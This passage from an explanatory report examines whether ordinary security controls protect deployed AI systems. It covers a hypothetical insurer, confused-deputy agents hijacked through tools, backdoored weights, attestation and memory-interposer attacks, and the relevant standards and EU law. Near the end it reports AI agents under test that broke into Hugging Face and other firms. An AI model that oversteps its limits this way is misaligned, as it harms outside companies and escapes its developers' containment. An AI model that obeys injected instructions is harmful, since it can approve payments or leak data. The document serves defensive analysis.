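| Sandboxing | Contains code hidden in a model file | Contains programs that a misled model writes, if they also run in a sandbox |
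| Limits on outgoing traffic | Block or slow the removal of data | Stop a misled agent from sending data to unlisted addresses |
| Logging | Helps to find and trace an intruder | Helps if it includes prompts, answers and actions |
| Refusal training | No help | Makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed |
| Content filters | No help | Block some forbidden requests and hidden instructions |

Refusal training and content filters cannot stop an intruder from copying a key from the gateway's settings, because copying it involves sending nothing to the model. An intruder who controls the server can also switch the filters off.

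Many of the controls that stop intruders also limit the damage from a misled model, because they restrict what a program can do, whatever triggers the action. They are therefore a better first purchase for the insurer than another prompt filter. But they can't correct a wrong answer. If a doctored estimate leads the model to recommend a payment, a claims handler may approve it even when every login and firewall is working properly.

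Lee sorts defences by the stage at which an attack enters. Signed software and key rotation address attacks on the infrastructure, and prompt filters address attacks in individual requests. Lee lists no defence that the operator can use on a running model against a backdoor planted during training.

### Why known controls still fail

The controls in the table existed before the incidents they would have stopped or limited. Aqua, a security company, did not replace all its credentials at once after the first Trivy theft, and LiteLLM relaxed its release rules in the week of the October attack.

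These can fairly be called failures to practise ordinary security rather than failures of ordinary security itself, but that makes the argument's conclusion less reassuring. If "ordinary security" means what companies usually do, it clearly does not stop ordinary flaws. If it means every control working correctly everywhere, the insurer would need this from its suppliers as well as its own staff, and it can't check most of the suppliers' work.

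If several controls are in place and one fails, the others may still stop an intruder. If an intruder had a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of three independent controls, the chance of getting past all three would be one in 1,000. But controls are seldom independent. One administrator's login may give access to the firewall's settings, the key store and the log, so an intruder who steals that login could defeat all three.

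Some security tools also need new information before they can recognise AI software. Yang and colleagues supplied more than 1,400 vulnerability rules covering over 75 AI components. Their scanner compares what a server reveals about itself with a list of known flaws, an old method that works well once someone has written the list. But they argue that fixed rules can't find every flaw in the connectors that link models to tools, where a malicious instruction may look like an ordinary tool description. Finding such instructions requires understanding language, so they use a language model and treat everything it reads as untrusted.

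### Whether AI models need anything stronger

Model files that contain programs need a kind of control that is already used for other files. Office documents have carried small programs, called macros, since the 1990s, and software makers eventually blocked many of them by default. AI developers are taking a similar approach with restricted loaders and formats that store only numbers.

AI gateways gather secrets in one place, as password managers and backup servers do, and companies can protect them with the same extra care. Agents are harder to protect because they can become what security specialists call a "confused deputy", a program that someone with few rights tricks into using its greater rights on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent with access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool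 that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

The usual remedy is to check whether the person who requested an action has the right to perform it. This is difficult when one prompt combines a claims handler's question, a claimant's estimate and a surveyor's report, because the software can't easily tell whose words led to the action. The insurer can require a person to approve payments, or give the agent no payment rights. Both measures are old, but an agent needs them more than an ordinary program does, because outsiders can influence it by writing to it.

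A larger difference from ordinary software is that nobody can check a model's weights by reading them, so an expert can't point to the part of a backdoored model that does the harm. Krawczyk and colleagues consider how companies might share warnings about malicious models as they already do for malware. Malware warnings often include the hash of a harmful file, but even slight fine-tuning changes a model's hash. They therefore examine ways of measuring whether a new model resembles a known bad one. This could help detect copies of a known backdoor, but not a new backdoor, because there would be no known example to compare it with.

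Theft that the owner can't undo is common in computer security. An insurer can't recall stolen medical reports, just as an AI company can't recall stolen model weights. The most valuable weights differ in how much a thief gains from one successful theft, which justifies spending more on prevention and less on plans for recovery. The higher levels of RAND's security scale include isolated networks and searches of staff, which go well beyond what most companies would call ordinary security.

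AI-assisted attackers threaten all software, not just AI systems, but they change which controls are adequate. Lee cites a case in which Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had automated 80–90% of a spying campaign, with people intervening only four to six times. Controls that wait for a person, such as a weekly log review or monthly updates, become weaker as attacks speed up, while a firewall rule works equally well against fast and slow attackers. The insurer may need to let software suspend a suspicious key automatically and accept that this will sometimes cut off a legitimate user.

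### Confidential computing and attestation

Encryption normally protects weights on disk and in transit, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to use them, so anyone who controls the server can copy them from memory. Confidential computing protects data during use by encrypting a protected program's memory with a key that stays inside the processor. The cloud company's administrators, and even the machine's operating system, can read only encrypted data. Recent Nvidia accelerators extend this protection by blocking outside access to their memory and encrypting data on its way in and out.

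The insurer still has to know that the rented machine is really using this protection. Attestation is a way for the machine to prove it:

1. As the protected software starts, the hardware records a hash of it.
2. The insurer sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that belongs to it.
4. The insurer uses the manufacturer's certificates to check the signature, and compares the hash with that of the software it approved.
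5. If everything matches, the insurer sends the key that decrypts the weights.

Until the last step, the machine holds only encrypted weights. This protects the insurer against a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the host's operating system. It does not protect against a flaw in the approved software, because attestation would still succeed if the insurer were running the version of vLLM with the video flaw. It also would not stop a thief with the insurer's API key from using the model.

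Confidential computing can have little effect on speed. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the accelerator. The insurer also needs suitable hardware and has to approve a new hash whenever it updates the software, and its engineers are less able to inspect a running program when something goes wrong.

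Three attacks published in September and October 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a machine could get round its memory encryption. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM, which needed about $50 of equipment, redirected the processor's memory requests. WireTap and TEE.fail recorded the encrypted data as it passed. The chips always produced the same encrypted output for the same data at the same address, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and use them to work out secret keys.

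TEE.fail was the most serious of these attacks for current AI servers because it worked on DDR5, the newer type of memory, with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers extracted keys that Intel's hardware uses for attestation. With such a key, a dishonest host could sign a false statement that an unprotected machine was protected, and the insurer would then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers also showed how to undermine attestation for Nvidia's accelerators. Intel and AMD responded that these protections do not cover attacks requiring physical access.

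That limit is reasonable against a remote intruder, who can't plug a circuit board into a machine in a locked building, but it is a poor one for a customer who bought the protection because it didn't trust the building's owner. Confidential computing therefore works best alongside guards, locks and inspections, and it can't fully replace trust in the host.

Whether ordinary security is enough for the insurer depends on what it deploys. A slightly altered public model that only answers questions needs ordinary security, done well. If the model can also run programs or make payments, the insurer needs to limit it more tightly than most software. A developer whose weights a state wants to steal also needs unusual buildings and hardware. None of these operators can use ordinary controls to confirm that the weights they approved are free of backdoors.

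### What governments and standards bodies ask for

Government agencies agree with much of the argument. *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US cyber security agency CISA, announced advice from the NSA and its allies on running AI systems developed by others. SecurityWeek quotes that advice as starting from the point that "AI systems are software systems." In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise call them "fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to protect them within existing security frameworks.

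The same agencies say that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems. They recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, fresh proof of identity before each sensitive action, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. They also want agents to prove through attestation that the code they are running is unmodified. Even with these measures, they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which implies that they do not consider ordinary controls enough for agents.

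The NSA and its counterparts gave more general advice in June 2026. They asked company leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, replace software that no longer receives updates, strengthen access controls and practise responding to break-ins. They said these actions are "not new, but are now urgent".

Europe has a finished standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal and cover the usual controls on access, suppliers, updates and logs. It also requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they release, and operators to repeat safety and security evaluations on released models before using them. Developers must also manage the risk from abilities that a system doesn't need, such as accepting several kinds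 of input when the application uses only one. This requirement would have helped against the vLLM flaw, because a company that had no use for video could have avoided running a video model.

ETSI treats AI security as a branch of computer security, but justifies a separate standard by citing differences from traditional software, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. It also warns that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk after operators have applied the controls. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard is not itself a law, so a company may follow it by choice or because a customer's contract requires it.

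American standards are less advanced. NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI through a series of overlays. Each overlay specifies how the controls apply to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including chat assistants, single agents and groups of agents. "Super Intelligence" in the title means AI in general, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST renamed the project in October. By then it had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for one of the uses, predictive models.

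A second project applies NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST accepted comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and held working sessions in April and May, but in November NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". Both projects extend existing catalogues of controls, so NIST also appears to think ordinary security is the right base. An American company that wants a detailed official list of controls for its agents has to work from drafts or borrow from elsewhere.

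### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes security a legal duty for high-risk AI systems (Article 15) and for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having systemic risk (Article 55).

| | Article 15 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The provider of a high-risk system | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| What it has to protect | The system, against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | The model and its physical infrastructure |
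| Standard required | An "appropriate" level of cybersecurity | An "adequate" level of cybersecurity |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines in late 2026 | Not yet, because the duty does not apply | Possible since 2 August 2026 |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes, as well as ordinary security weaknesses, so a provider could not comply just by securing its servers. Article 55 is more relevant to stolen weights because it extends to the buildings and machines where a model is kept.

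Article 15 was originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to December 2027, partly because technical standards that would help companies comply were late. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms the new date. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, from the law firm Steptoe, notes that the change did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties began in August 2025, although under Article 113 of the Act the providers of these models could not be fined until August 2026.

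If the insurer operated in the EU, Article 15 might not apply to its model for warehouse claims. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not claims for flooded stock. European data-protection law already requires the insurer to protect claimants' medical reports, whatever software processes them.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, explain that a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model is responsible for the system's final compliance, even though it may lack the technical information it needs from the model's developer. For example, an insurer that used an outside provider's model to price health policies could document its own logins and firewalls, but would depend on the provider for evidence about the model.

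The first test of the EU's rules on general-purpose models involves AI systems that broke into other companies' systems. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported on the European Commission's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, and some argue that a research exemption applies because the models were being tested (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

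On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations into agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A decision could clarify how well developers must contain their models during tests, but it might not settle how well they must protect them from theft.
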